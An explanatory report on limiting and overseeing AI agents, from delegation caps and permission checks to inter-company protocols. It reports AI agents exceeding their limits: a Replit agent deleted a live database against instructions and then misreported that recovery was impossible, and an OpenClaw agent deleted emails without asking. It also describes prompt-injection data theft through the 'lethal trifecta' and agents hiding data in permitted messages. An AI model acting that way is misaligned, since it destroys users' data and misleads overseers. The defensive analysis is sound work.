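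A deployer would depend on an AI agent in much the same way if it learned of problems only from the agent. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it not to make changes. Its messages then wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which protects the data whatever the agent reports. The retailer's rule that agents must refer unusual orders to a person has a similar weakness if the agent decides which orders are unusual. A payment system that blocks every order above £5,000 does not rely on the agent's judgement.

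### Local habits over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to an operation that protected the Kurdish population by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area. Scott Snook, an organisational researcher and army officer, found in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that many of the people involved were doing what had become normal in their own units.

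Headquarters had issued common rules for the no-fly zone. Fighters had to search it with radar before other aircraft entered, and aircraft inside it had to use a particular radio frequency and identification code. Each unit then fitted these rules into its daily work. The helicopter crews often had to carry people to villages at short notice, so they became used to entering before the fighters. Once inside the zone, they also kept using the frequency and code meant for outside it.

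On the day of the accident, the fighter pilots expected the zone to be empty. Their equipment did not get a consistent friendly response from the helicopters, and the helicopter crews could not hear them because they were on a different radio frequency. The pilots flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers in a radar aircraft were responsible for tracking both groups and had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier, but they did not warn the fighter pilots.

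Snook calls the gradual departure of local practice from written rules "practical drift". People write common rules for situations in which units depend closely on one another. On most days the units rarely interact, so some of the rules seem unnecessary, and each unit adopts habits that suit its own work. These habits do no harm until the units suddenly depend on one another, when each follows its own habits but assumes that the others are following the written rules.

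Helicopters regularly entered the zone early and used the wrong frequency, which was a warning sign. Controllers could have reported this, but they had come to see it as normal, and the operation had run for three years without such an accident. Headquarters also contributed, because the daily schedule gave the fighter pilots little information about helicopter flights. Afterwards, the US military gave crews more training in the rules for using force and coordinated helicopter and fighter flights more closely. Stricter enforcement alone might not have lasted, since the crews had a practical reason for flying early. Headquarters needed either to change the rule or to make it workable.

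An AI agent can stop following a rule because it has lost the text that contains it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to ask first. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped her instruction. This failure was sudden, while the drift Snook describes is gradual, but in both cases someone relied on a rule that was no longer being followed. Employees can also cause gradual drift in agents. If teams at the retailer keep adding exceptions to their agents' instructions, headquarters may end up with a common policy that no agent follows.

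### Whether these cases count against decentralisation

Investigators studied these organisations because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often delegation fails. Suppose 1,000 organisations delegate a decision and 100 do not, and 1 per cent of each group has a disaster. A list of disasters would contain ten organisations that delegated and one that did not, even though both groups faced the same risk. A fair comparison must include organisations that did not fail, as the experiment with Punjab's purchasing officers did.

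In May 2019, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, pointed out that US airlines had suffered one passenger death in ten years, over 90 million flights. For much of that time, manufacturers had been doing most of the certification work on their own aircraft. This record makes it hard to argue that delegated certification usually produces unsafe aircraft. But it also reflects the quality of pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it does not show that delegation made flying safer. It also covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

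Comparing parts of the same organisation can be more informative. Wells Fargo's regions shared the same national leadership and sales system, but California and Arizona had considerably more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states. The bank's overall structure can't explain that difference. The directors linked it partly to regional managers who put extra pressure on staff, so some of the harm came from how local managers used their freedom.

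Central bodies caused or worsened the harm in other ways. Barings' head office paid for Leeson's trading. At the FAA, senior managers overruled their own specialists on Boeing designs, including one for the 787's lightning protection. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. Giving these bodies more decisions to make would not have helped unless they had also used their existing powers better.

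Someone who favours central control could reply that delegation had left the centre too weak to do its job. This is partly true of the FAA, where 47 people had to oversee the work of 1,500, and of Wells Fargo, where risk officers answered to the business they were meant to check. It is less convincing for Barings, because the auditors had already identified the problem and the London head office controlled the cash.

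Organisations that run AI agents can study a random sample of ordinary work as well as failures. If the retailer compared 500 randomly chosen orders with its suppliers' records and found no mismatches, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of all orders in that period had one. But the sample would reveal little about situations that had not yet arisen. A similar check of flights over northern Iraq before April 1994 would have found no shootdowns, though it could have found helicopters on the wrong frequency.

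## Setting limits on what an agent may do

Barings limited the risks that its Singapore trader could take, but did not enforce the limits. Even an enforced limit does little good if it is set at the wrong level. Shops run out of stock if the retail group caps its purchasing agents' orders too low, and a cap that is too high barely changes what the agents order. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to choose such limits in a field called delegation theory.

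### The best cap in a simple case

The theory has a principal, who has the right to decide but lacks information, and an agent, who has the information but different aims. The agent is usually a person, such as a branch manager. The principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose from it, rather than approving each decision. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits this approach to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that in a simple standard case the best permitted set is an unbroken range. In that case the agent always wants more than the principal does, so only the top of the range matters, and it acts as a cap.

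Suppose a shop needs between 0 and 1,000 umbrellas a week, with every number equally likely. The need is expressed here as a fraction of 1,000. Headquarters wants each order to match the need but doesn't know the need. The purchasing agent does, but its instructions stress never running out, so it orders 0.2 (200 umbrellas) more than the shop needs. The loss is the square of the gap between the order and the need, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

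With no cap, the gap is always 0.2, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. If headquarters places the orders without knowing the need, its best choice is to order 0.5 every week, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The biased agent does better than headquarters because its orders rise and fall with the shop's needs.

Now suppose headquarters lets the agent decide but caps orders at 0.8. In the 60 per cent of weeks when the need is below 0.6, the cap changes nothing, and the loss is still 0.040. In the other weeks the agent orders exactly 0.8. The gap then varies from 0.2 too many to 0.2 too few, and the average loss is only 0.013. Over all weeks,

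expected loss = 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013 = 0.029.

According to Ball and Gao, the best cap equals the average need in the weeks when it binds. A cap of 0.8 meets this condition because it binds when the need is between 0.6 and 1, and the average need in those weeks is 0.8. A cap of 0.7 would bind whenever the need was above 0.5. The average need in those weeks would be 0.75, so the capped orders would be too small on average. Under these assumptions, the best cap is always 1 minus the bias.

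| Agent's bias | Best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss if uninformed headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the agent would order at least 0.5 even if the shop needed nothing, so with a cap of 0.5 it places the same order every week. Headquarters could place that order itself, so delegating no longer has an advantage. At a bias of 0.3, an agent with no cap does worse than headquarters, but one with the right cap does clearly better. A company that sees an unrestricted agent perform badly should therefore try a limit before it takes the decision away from the agent.

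### When a simple cap is not the best limit

The best set of permitted decisions is not always an unbroken range. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied agents whose bias changes with conditions. Ball and Gao explain that a range remains best if the bias changes little, but that the principal should permit just two decisions if the bias changes a lot. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best permitted set more generally and found that a range is best when the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's.

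Ball and Gao's model covers an agent who has to make an effort to learn the local conditions. The principal may then do best to forbid the decision the agent would make without checking. For example, if a manager orders about 500 umbrellas whenever he hasn't looked at the shelves, headquarters could ban orders of around 500 to make guessing less attractive. With a software agent, headquarters could more simply reject any order that lacks a current stock count.

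Headquarters may also not know how often each level of need occurs. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that, when the bias is constant, a principal in this position protects herself best by drawing the cap at random. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds a different rule, which combines one fixed default decision with a separate range whose ends are random. Both results depend on particular assumptions, and *Random Cap* describes its own as a benchmark rather than a universal claim. A retailer would probably gain more from a few months of sales records than from a random cap.

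A budget that covers several decisions can work where separate caps fail. Suppose the agent also orders coats and over-orders both products by the same amount. Headquarters could fix the total at 1 and let the agent choose the split. If the shop needs 0.9 of umbrellas and 0.3 of coats, the agent orders 0.8 and 0.2. Its bias doesn't affect the split because it applies equally to both products. If the two needs are independent, the combined loss averages 0.083 however large the bias is, which is half of what it would be if headquarters ordered 0.5 of each.

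This example comes from Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022). Fixing the total is the best rule once the bias reaches 0.5, but not at smaller biases. With a bias of 0.2, separate caps of 0.8 give a loss of 0.059, compared with 0.083 for a fixed total. Kleiner finds that the best rule at smaller biases lets the agent have more of one product in return for less of the other, at a rate that varies with the amounts. He also cites a result by Alex Frankel that a suitable budget comes close to the best possible outcome per decision as the number of independent decisions grows. But needs are often not independent. If a wet week raises demand for both umbrellas and coats, a fixed total leaves the shop short of both.

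### Four kinds of limit

The theory treats a limit as a number, but deployers can restrict agents in other ways. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) distinguishes limits on information, computation, authority and "affordances" (the actions open to an agent).

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Example for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the agent can see | It sees stock levels and suppliers' prices but no customer records |
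| Computation | How much processing it can use | It stops after 20 minutes on one order, so it can't repeat the same steps all night |
| Authority | What it may decide on the group's behalf | It may commit up to £5,000 an order |
| Available actions | What its tools let it do | It has a tool for placing orders but none for changing a supplier's bank details |

An agent may be able to do things it isn't authorised to do. If headquarters forbids an agent to change bank details but leaves it a tool for changing them, the group is relying on the agent to obey. Taking the tool away is safer. For the same reason, Hyland and colleagues warn that a weak agent with excessive permissions may be dangerous, and say that a powerful planner may be acceptable if it can't carry out its plans.

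Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit, such as a permission system, blocks an action. A soft limit discourages it, for example by lowering the agent's score during training each time it places a large order. The agent can still place a large order when that seems worthwhile, but nobody can be sure it won't do so at the wrong time.

Hyland and colleagues accept that restricted agents can do less with the same amount of computing, and that some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to divide among specialists. They argue that the added safety is well worth this loss. Their position paper gives reasons for this view but does not test it with an experiment.

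### One order from start to finish

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent proposes to buy 300 umbrellas for £3,600. Software outside the agent first checks its login to establish which agent sent the request and which team is responsible for it, which is harder when the agent belongs to another organisation. The software then checks whether the agent has permission to buy from this supplier, and whether the order is within the £5,000 limit per order and a weekly limit of £15,000. The agent has already spent £9,000 this week, so the order is within both limits. The software should set the £3,600 aside at once, because otherwise it could approve two orders sent in the same second against the same unspent money.

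An order can pass all these checks and still be a bad idea. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to pay refunds up to a certain amount. The permission doesn't show whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval, or whether the company has suspended refunds that week. The paper's system, AgentBound, therefore checks three things before each action: the agent's permission, rules signed by its owner, and a "site action contract" that describes what the action does on the other party's system and whether it can be reversed.

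Each of the three gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one applies. If the agent has permission to buy the umbrellas but the owner's rules require review for a new supplier, a person must review the order before it goes through. Her approval satisfies the review, but it can't override a denial based on the agent's permission.

If the verdict is to permit the order, the software sends it. The software also stores a signed record of the proposed action, the permission, the version of the rules in force, each verdict and the outcome. An auditor can later run the same action through the same rules and check that the verdict matches. This would show whether the software applied the rules correctly, but not whether the shop needed what it ordered.

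AgentBound is untested. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that would measure how often the system reaches the right verdict and how many violations get through, but they have not reported results. They also assume that the agent can't act without passing the check. If a team has given its agent a password for the supplier's website, the agent can order there without AgentBound checking the order.

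### Helpers and running totals

Agents can start helper agents. If a purchasing agent with a £5,000 limit could give its helper a £50,000 limit, it could use the helper to place orders above its own limit. A helper's authority must therefore never exceed that of the agent that started it, whether in money, suppliers or time. AgentBound applies a similar principle to agents that run at regular intervals. The owner signs a long-lasting grant, which can't itself authorise an order. For each run, the software creates a short-lived permission that stays within the grant and refers to the latest version of the owner's rules. If headquarters changes the rules, the new ones apply to each of these agents from its next run.

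When an agent starts helpers, their combined spending must stay within the agent's own limit. After the umbrella order, the agent has £2,400 left for the week. If it starts ten helpers and gives each a copy of that allowance, together they can spend £24,000, even though no single helper spends more than £2,400. The software has to divide the £2,400 among them or charge all their orders to the same balance.

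Running totals are also necessary when an agent works alone. A cap on each order limits the damage from one mistake, but an agent can repeat a mistake many times or split an £18,000 purchase into four orders of £4,500. A weekly limit of £15,000 stops both. It should cover the previous seven days rather than the calendar week, or the agent could spend £15,000 on Sunday night and another £15,000 on Monday morning. Headquarters also needs totals for each supplier and for the whole group, in case all 40 agents order at once.

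### Why difficulty is a poor guide

Limits on an agent should depend on whether someone can undo the action and on how many people or systems it reaches, rather than on how difficult the task is, because an easy task can do a lot of harm. Sending an email to every customer is easy, but nobody can take it back. It therefore needs a tighter limit than planning next winter's product range, which is difficult but produces a draft that a buyer can throw away.

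| | Affects one shop or customer | Affects the whole group or many customers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The agent acts freely, for example when it moves a delivery slot | The agent tries the change on a small scale first, for example when it reorders products on the website |
| Hard to undo | The agent acts up to a cap, for example when it pays a refund | A person approves first, for example before an email to every customer |

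Success at a difficult task is weak evidence that an agent will get an easy one right. An agent that plans an excellent product range might still misread a delivery date. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning high in some areas and low in others. They also distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials.

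A deployer can sometimes make an action easier to undo. If the retailer's software holds each order for an hour before sending it, staff or another program can cancel it in that time. The deployer should also be careful about whose description of an action it accepts. In AgentBound, the site action contract covers reversibility, and a supplier who wants more orders may describe them as easier to cancel than they are.

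### Written rules and stated intent

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that rules which only permit or deny actions leave out much of what organisations need. An organisation's rules also create duties, waive them in certain cases and settle which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Logicians call rules of this kind "deontic". In one of their examples, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. It must then report the payment to the US financial-crime authority, but this duty is waived if the recipient is on an exempt list.

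Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei, which checks each action outside the language model. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. In the approval office with 48 requests a week, a decision took half a week on average, so a machine check can avoid almost all that delay. But the measurements cover only speed, not how many harmful actions the rules would stop. The prototype also only simulated the check on approval credentials. And although the software can register a duty and raise an alarm if a deadline passes, it can't guarantee that the agent will fulfil the duty.

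AgenticRei denies any action that no rule permits. This is cautious, but it blocks useful actions that nobody thought of. If a pipe bursts and no rule lets the agent hire a plumber, it has to turn to a person for help. Rules can also permit an action that turns out to be a mistake. If a supplier writes that one batch of umbrellas has a faulty spring, the software will still approve an order for that batch when a rule permits umbrella orders and no rule covers faulty springs.

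An agent that understands what the rules are for might avoid this mistake, as a good officer does under mission command. OpenAI has tried to describe this understanding in its Model Spec, a public statement of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

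The Spec also gives an order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new part explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. In the umbrella example, the supplier's letter is context, and the model should infer that the group doesn't want to sell faulty goods.

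Whether models will do this reliably is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness if the purpose is to guide models in cases the rules don't cover. Joshi and colleagues point to a similar problem in A2AS, an industry framework that relies mainly on the model to interpret security rules. Its designers accept that the model's reasoning can vary and that it may misread a rule or follow only part of it.

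The two approaches can work together if the agent may use its judgement only to do less than the rules permit. It could hold back an order for faulty umbrellas, or ask a person about it, but it could never decide that the group's real aims justify spending £6,000. If its judgement is poor, the group loses some good orders, but the agent still can't exceed its cap.

Some products already combine judgement with separate checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set rules for what the agents can do on their own, with a separate check before the agents act. For persistent agents that it runs itself, OpenAI uses automatic review, monitoring and a restricted workspace called a sandbox.

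### How limits fail

A limit may apply to the wrong quantity. The £5,000 cap restricts the price of an order, but the harm may come from its terms. If a purchasing agent signs up to a cleaning service at £400 a month for three years, the first payment is far below the cap, but the group has committed £14,400. The software should count the whole commitment against the cap. Even then, the cap would not stop the agent from accepting a clause that bars the group from using other suppliers.

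Exceptions can also accumulate. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial services, where organisations gradually relax an agent's confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds. Eventually the agent can take high-risk actions while the organisation still oversees it as a cautious pilot. If the retailer raised its £5,000 limit by 10 per cent every three months, the limit would be above £10,700 after two years, although nobody had decided to double it. Joshi and colleagues propose storing the threshold in the policy, so that raising it is a recorded change. They also want local teams to be able to add rules without overriding headquarters' rules, but nobody has yet worked out a formal protocol.

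Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent can read customer records, read emails from strangers and send emails. A stranger could email it a hidden instruction to send back the customer list. If the agent followed the instruction, it would leak the data without exceeding its permissions. Security researchers call this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with only two of the three can't complete the theft alone.

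Hyland and colleagues propose giving the three permissions to separate agents and checking what passes between them. But agents can recreate the combination by delegating. An agent that reads strangers' emails might ask a second agent for a "summary of our customers" and pass the result to a third agent for sending. An agent can also hide forbidden information in a permitted message, such as a search query. Headquarters therefore has to check which agents can contact one another as well as what each may do. Ten permissions already give 120 possible combinations of three, so headquarters would need software to search for the dangerous ones.

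Checks on actions also can't stop an attacker who stays within the rules. Both AgentBound and AgenticRei leave the agent's reasoning unprotected. Suppose a dishonest supplier on the approved list tricks the agent into buying 400 umbrellas that the shop doesn't need. If no rule covers the shop's needs, the order will pass the checks.

### When to widen a limit

A deployer can start with a tight limit and loosen it as the agent builds a good track record, much as India's government gave profitable state-owned firms larger spending limits. People often call this earned autonomy. Joshi and colleagues would make each change a recorded decision, but recording a change doesn't determine what evidence should justify it.

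Suppose headquarters is considering raising the agent's order limit from £5,000 to £10,000. A thousand good orders below £5,000 would be weak evidence for the change, because larger orders may involve different suppliers and longer contracts. Orders between £5,000 and £10,000 that the agent proposed and a person reviewed would be much better evidence.

The number of these orders headquarters needs to see before it drops the review depends on what a mistake would cost. In one example, each review costs £40 in delay and staff time, a bad order loses £2,000, and reviewers catch every bad order. Dropping the review then saves money only if fewer than 2 per cent of proposed orders are bad. After 60 orders with no bad ones, headquarters can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 5 per cent. It would need about 150 orders with no bad ones to be equally confident that the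 rate is below 2 per cent.

A reviewer's approval doesn't prove that an order was good, since people who review many requests may stop reading them carefully. Headquarters should also check what happened afterwards, such as whether the stock sold. The orders should span a long enough period to cover different conditions. Forty identical agents could place 150 orders in a few days, but if it rained every day, headquarters would learn little about how the agents behave in dry weather.

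The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In the umbrella model, the best cap is 1 minus the bias, so if better instructions reduced the agent's over-ordering from 0.2 to 0.1, headquarters should raise the cap from 0.8 to 0.9. The software should record each order before reducing it to the cap. Otherwise headquarters can't measure the bias, because a final order of 0.8 could have started as 0.81 or 1.2.

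An agent's good track record may no longer apply after the agent changes. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, so when an agent gets new instructions or a new model, headquarters should test it again before relying on old results. Hyland and colleagues suggest turning a successful solution into a fixed procedure that a narrow agent reuses, which makes its success rate and typical failures easier to measure.

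For some actions, an agent could not realistically build a record long enough to justify dropping approval. If a mistaken email to every customer would cost £1 million and approving each email costs £40, dropping approval saves money on average only if the agent makes this mistake less than once in 25,000 emails. Headquarters would need about 75,000 emails without such a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low. Even at 150 emails a month, far more than any customer would tolerate, this would take more than 40 years.

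## Making independently run agents compatible

The retail group can enforce a £5,000 limit on its own purchasing agents because their orders pass through its software. It has no such control over a supplier's agent. Before their agents can trade, the two companies have to agree on how the agents will find and recognise each other and interpret each other's messages, and on how each company will check and stop its own agents.

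### One purchase between two companies

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent has to buy 300 umbrellas at £12 each from a manufacturer's sales agent. It first has to find that agent, either by searching a public registry or by starting from a web address that someone at the shop has already checked. A registry offers more choice, but dishonest companies can list themselves there too.

The purchasing agent then needs to verify whom the sales agent represents. The sales agent presents a credential, a digitally signed statement linking it to the manufacturer, and the retailer's software checks the signature. The check can show that the agent belongs to the manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer makes good umbrellas.

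The manufacturer also needs proof that the purchasing agent may spend £3,600, and that this authority is still valid. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects the figure during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the corrected limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed would have prevented this.

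The agents can also exchange a correctly formatted order and interpret it differently. "Delivery Friday" could mean that the umbrellas leave the factory on Friday or that they reach the shop that day. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a shared vocabulary, and that both agents restate the terms in a structured form before either commits. Software could then compare the two statements and hold the order if they differ.

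To process a payment, a bank or card network has to know which account to charge and whether its owner agreed. The companies should also decide in advance who bears the loss if an agent places an order by mistake.

Finally, they need a record that both will accept. Each company has its own log, but in a dispute neither has much reason to trust the other's. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of what its own agents did, and that a shared identity system link the two records. The manufacturer's signature would prove that it had vouched for a record saying the umbrellas had left the factory, but not that they had actually left.

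### What a common standard saves

If every pair of companies builds its own connection, *n* companies need

n(n − 1)/2

connections. With a shared protocol, each company connects once.

| Organisations | Separate connections between pairs | Connections to one shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 500 |

The saving is smaller in practice because most companies don't trade with all the others. If each of 50 companies has four partners, they need only 100 separate connections, twice as many as with a shared protocol. But they would have to build a new connection whenever one of them changed supplier.

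Much of the benefit disappears if the market splits between incompatible protocols. If 25 of the companies use one protocol and 25 use another, 625 of the 1,225 pairs can't deal with each other. Reid and colleagues warn that the market could split this way if large vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. A translation service could connect the two groups, but its operator could delay or block any message between them.

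A shared protocol also saves only technical work. The companies must still agree on terms of trade, either pair by pair or in one agreement that everyone signs. Reid and colleagues point to a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. If each pair of banks had made a separate agreement, they would have needed 78.

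### What the main protocols do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A program called a server lists the tools it offers and the information each one needs. If the retailer connected an MCP server to its stock database, any agent that supports MCP could look up how many umbrellas a shop has. MCP includes a way to log in to remote servers, but the retailer still has to decide what each agent may see or spend.

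The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in 2025, covers messages between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" with its skills, its address and the ways to log in. Another agent can send it a task and follow whether the task is in progress, waiting for information or complete. It can also ask for the task to be cancelled, though this may not be possible. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions or reasoning, so competitors can use A2A without giving away secrets, but a retailer can't see why a supplier's agent turned down an order. A2A doesn't define commercial terms such as "delivery".

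Payment protocols mainly provide proof of consent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer can sign a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and at what price, or one that approves a particular basket. A bank can check a disputed payment against these mandates. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent pay with a token limited to a given seller and a maximum amount. Reid and colleagues report that with Mastercard's agent payments in Australia, the shop, its bank and the card issuer can all see that an agent made the purchase. None of this shows whether the agent chose well or understood what the customer wanted.

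The companies that created MCP and A2A have handed them to non-profit bodies. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. These transfers make it harder for one company to change a protocol for its own benefit, although businesses that sell AI agents still have much of the influence.

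MCP is already widely used. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. AI systems now seem to write many of the tools on these servers. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. More than 100 companies had declared support for A2A by mid-2025, but a company can support a protocol without trading through it. Deliberate links between agents were still rare among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted a year later.

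The US government is encouraging industry to write standards rather than writing them itself. Its standards institute, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, warning that innovators might otherwise face a "fragmented ecosystem". ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, fostering open-source protocols, and advancing research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury described public comment processes and listening sessions with deadlines in March and April, so NIST was still gathering views then. In August, Reid and colleagues found that the credentials such standards would need still had no widely trusted issuer.

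### Identity and reputation between strangers

In a federation, where companies run their own agents under agreed rules, the members can agree to have one body verify each member's identity and issue its credentials. The agreement can also require members to report incidents and test their agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests because no member can see inside the others' agents. Without joint tests, the retailer would have to test against its own imitations of its suppliers' agents, and the results would depend on how well it had guessed their behaviour.

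In an open environment, nobody can require a supplier's agent to carry a credential. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but according to Reid and colleagues, no organisation has the standing or funding to issue credentials to everyone. They compare this with web encryption, which became nearly universal after a free, automated service called Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to cover agents that people run for themselves.

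Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the retailer has no reliable way to tell every company that might still accept it. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Reputation systems can't work well without reliable identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. If one person used 88 agents to post false five-star reviews of a poor supplier with 20 honest reviews averaging three stars, the supplier's average would rise to 4.6. A reputation system could resist this kind of deception, known as a Sybil attack, by tying every agent to a verified person or company and counting each owner once.

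Honest reviews can also mislead, because language models that summarise them tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects this bias.

An agent could instead judge a supplier by how it behaves, but agents may be bad at this. Reid and colleagues describe a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. A retailer is therefore safer if any agent that deals with strangers has a narrow job and few permissions. An agent that only copies details from invoices into a database can do little harm if an invoice is false. But it also can't bargain with new suppliers, and being able to do that is one of the main attractions of an open network.

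### When compatible agents are still hard to control

A supplier may be able to read an order for "300 umbrellas, £3,600" but not tell whether the retailer authorised it. The retailer's agent would be easier to control if the order also included the agent's authority expiry time, an address where the supplier can check that the retailer hasn't withdrawn that authority, and a reference number that appears in both companies' logs. The supplier's software would then have to refuse orders that failed the check, or the extra information would change nothing.

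Carrying limits in messages is harder, because a supplier that learns the retailer's agent can spend up to £5,000 might raise its price towards that figure. A payment service could solve this by confirming that an order is within the limit without revealing the limit.

Some experimental evidence suggests that communication alone isn't enough. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents shared a limited resource. The agents used it with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish anyone who broke them, but failed when they could only talk. The study involved five agents under a single owner, so it's weak evidence about how different companies' agents would behave.

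Ruan and Zhang also offer a way to measure how much of a joint system a person can see:

visible share = connections the person can see / all connections.

If an umbrella order passes through ten connections between programs and the retailer can see six, the visible share is 60 per cent. When several companies take part, each sees less than 100 per cent because none can see the connections inside the others. Ruan and Zhang propose recording every connection on a public ledger, which would raise the share to 100 per cent but would not show what each program does internally. Many companies would probably object, since competitors could see who supplies them.

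### Closed platforms and open networks

A trading network becomes more useful to its members as more companies join, which economists call a network effect. This also makes the network harder to leave. A retailer that moved from a network with 49 other members to a better one with five would have 44 fewer trading partners, unless others moved as well. It could join both if their rules allowed it, but would have to pay for both.

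Identity systems can add to this lock-in. Reid and colleagues warn that these systems are vulnerable to it, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' systems work together. If the retailer's agents have built up a good reputation under one vendor's credentials, they may have to rebuild it if the retailer switches vendors. The current vendor can then raise its prices or weaken its controls with less risk of losing the retailer.

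*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild et al., 2025) describes a future in which consumers' assistant agents deal with businesses' service agents. It distinguishes "unscripted" interactions, which don't follow a fixed sequence of steps, from "unrestricted" ones, in which any agent may deal with any other. Better models and protocols can make interactions unscripted, but whether they are also unrestricted depends on how the market works and who governs it. The result could be an open web of agents or a set of "walled gardens" whose owners decide which agents may enter.

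A closed platform is easier to control than an open network because its owner can vet agents, log both sides of a deal, reverse a payment and expel an agent within minutes. But the owner can use the same powers to keep out agents that would send customers to a competitor. An open network gives buyers and sellers more choice, but makes it harder for anyone to stop an agent that cheats them.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been arguing in court over whether Amazon can block an AI agent that its customers use. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts, but on 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the case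 depended on the meaning of "accesses" in a federal anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the page. The judges therefore concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

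The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. But the ruling is fairly narrow. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as the court's answer to a new question on the facts presented. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran entirely on its developer's servers. The ruling also left Amazon free to rely on its terms of service.

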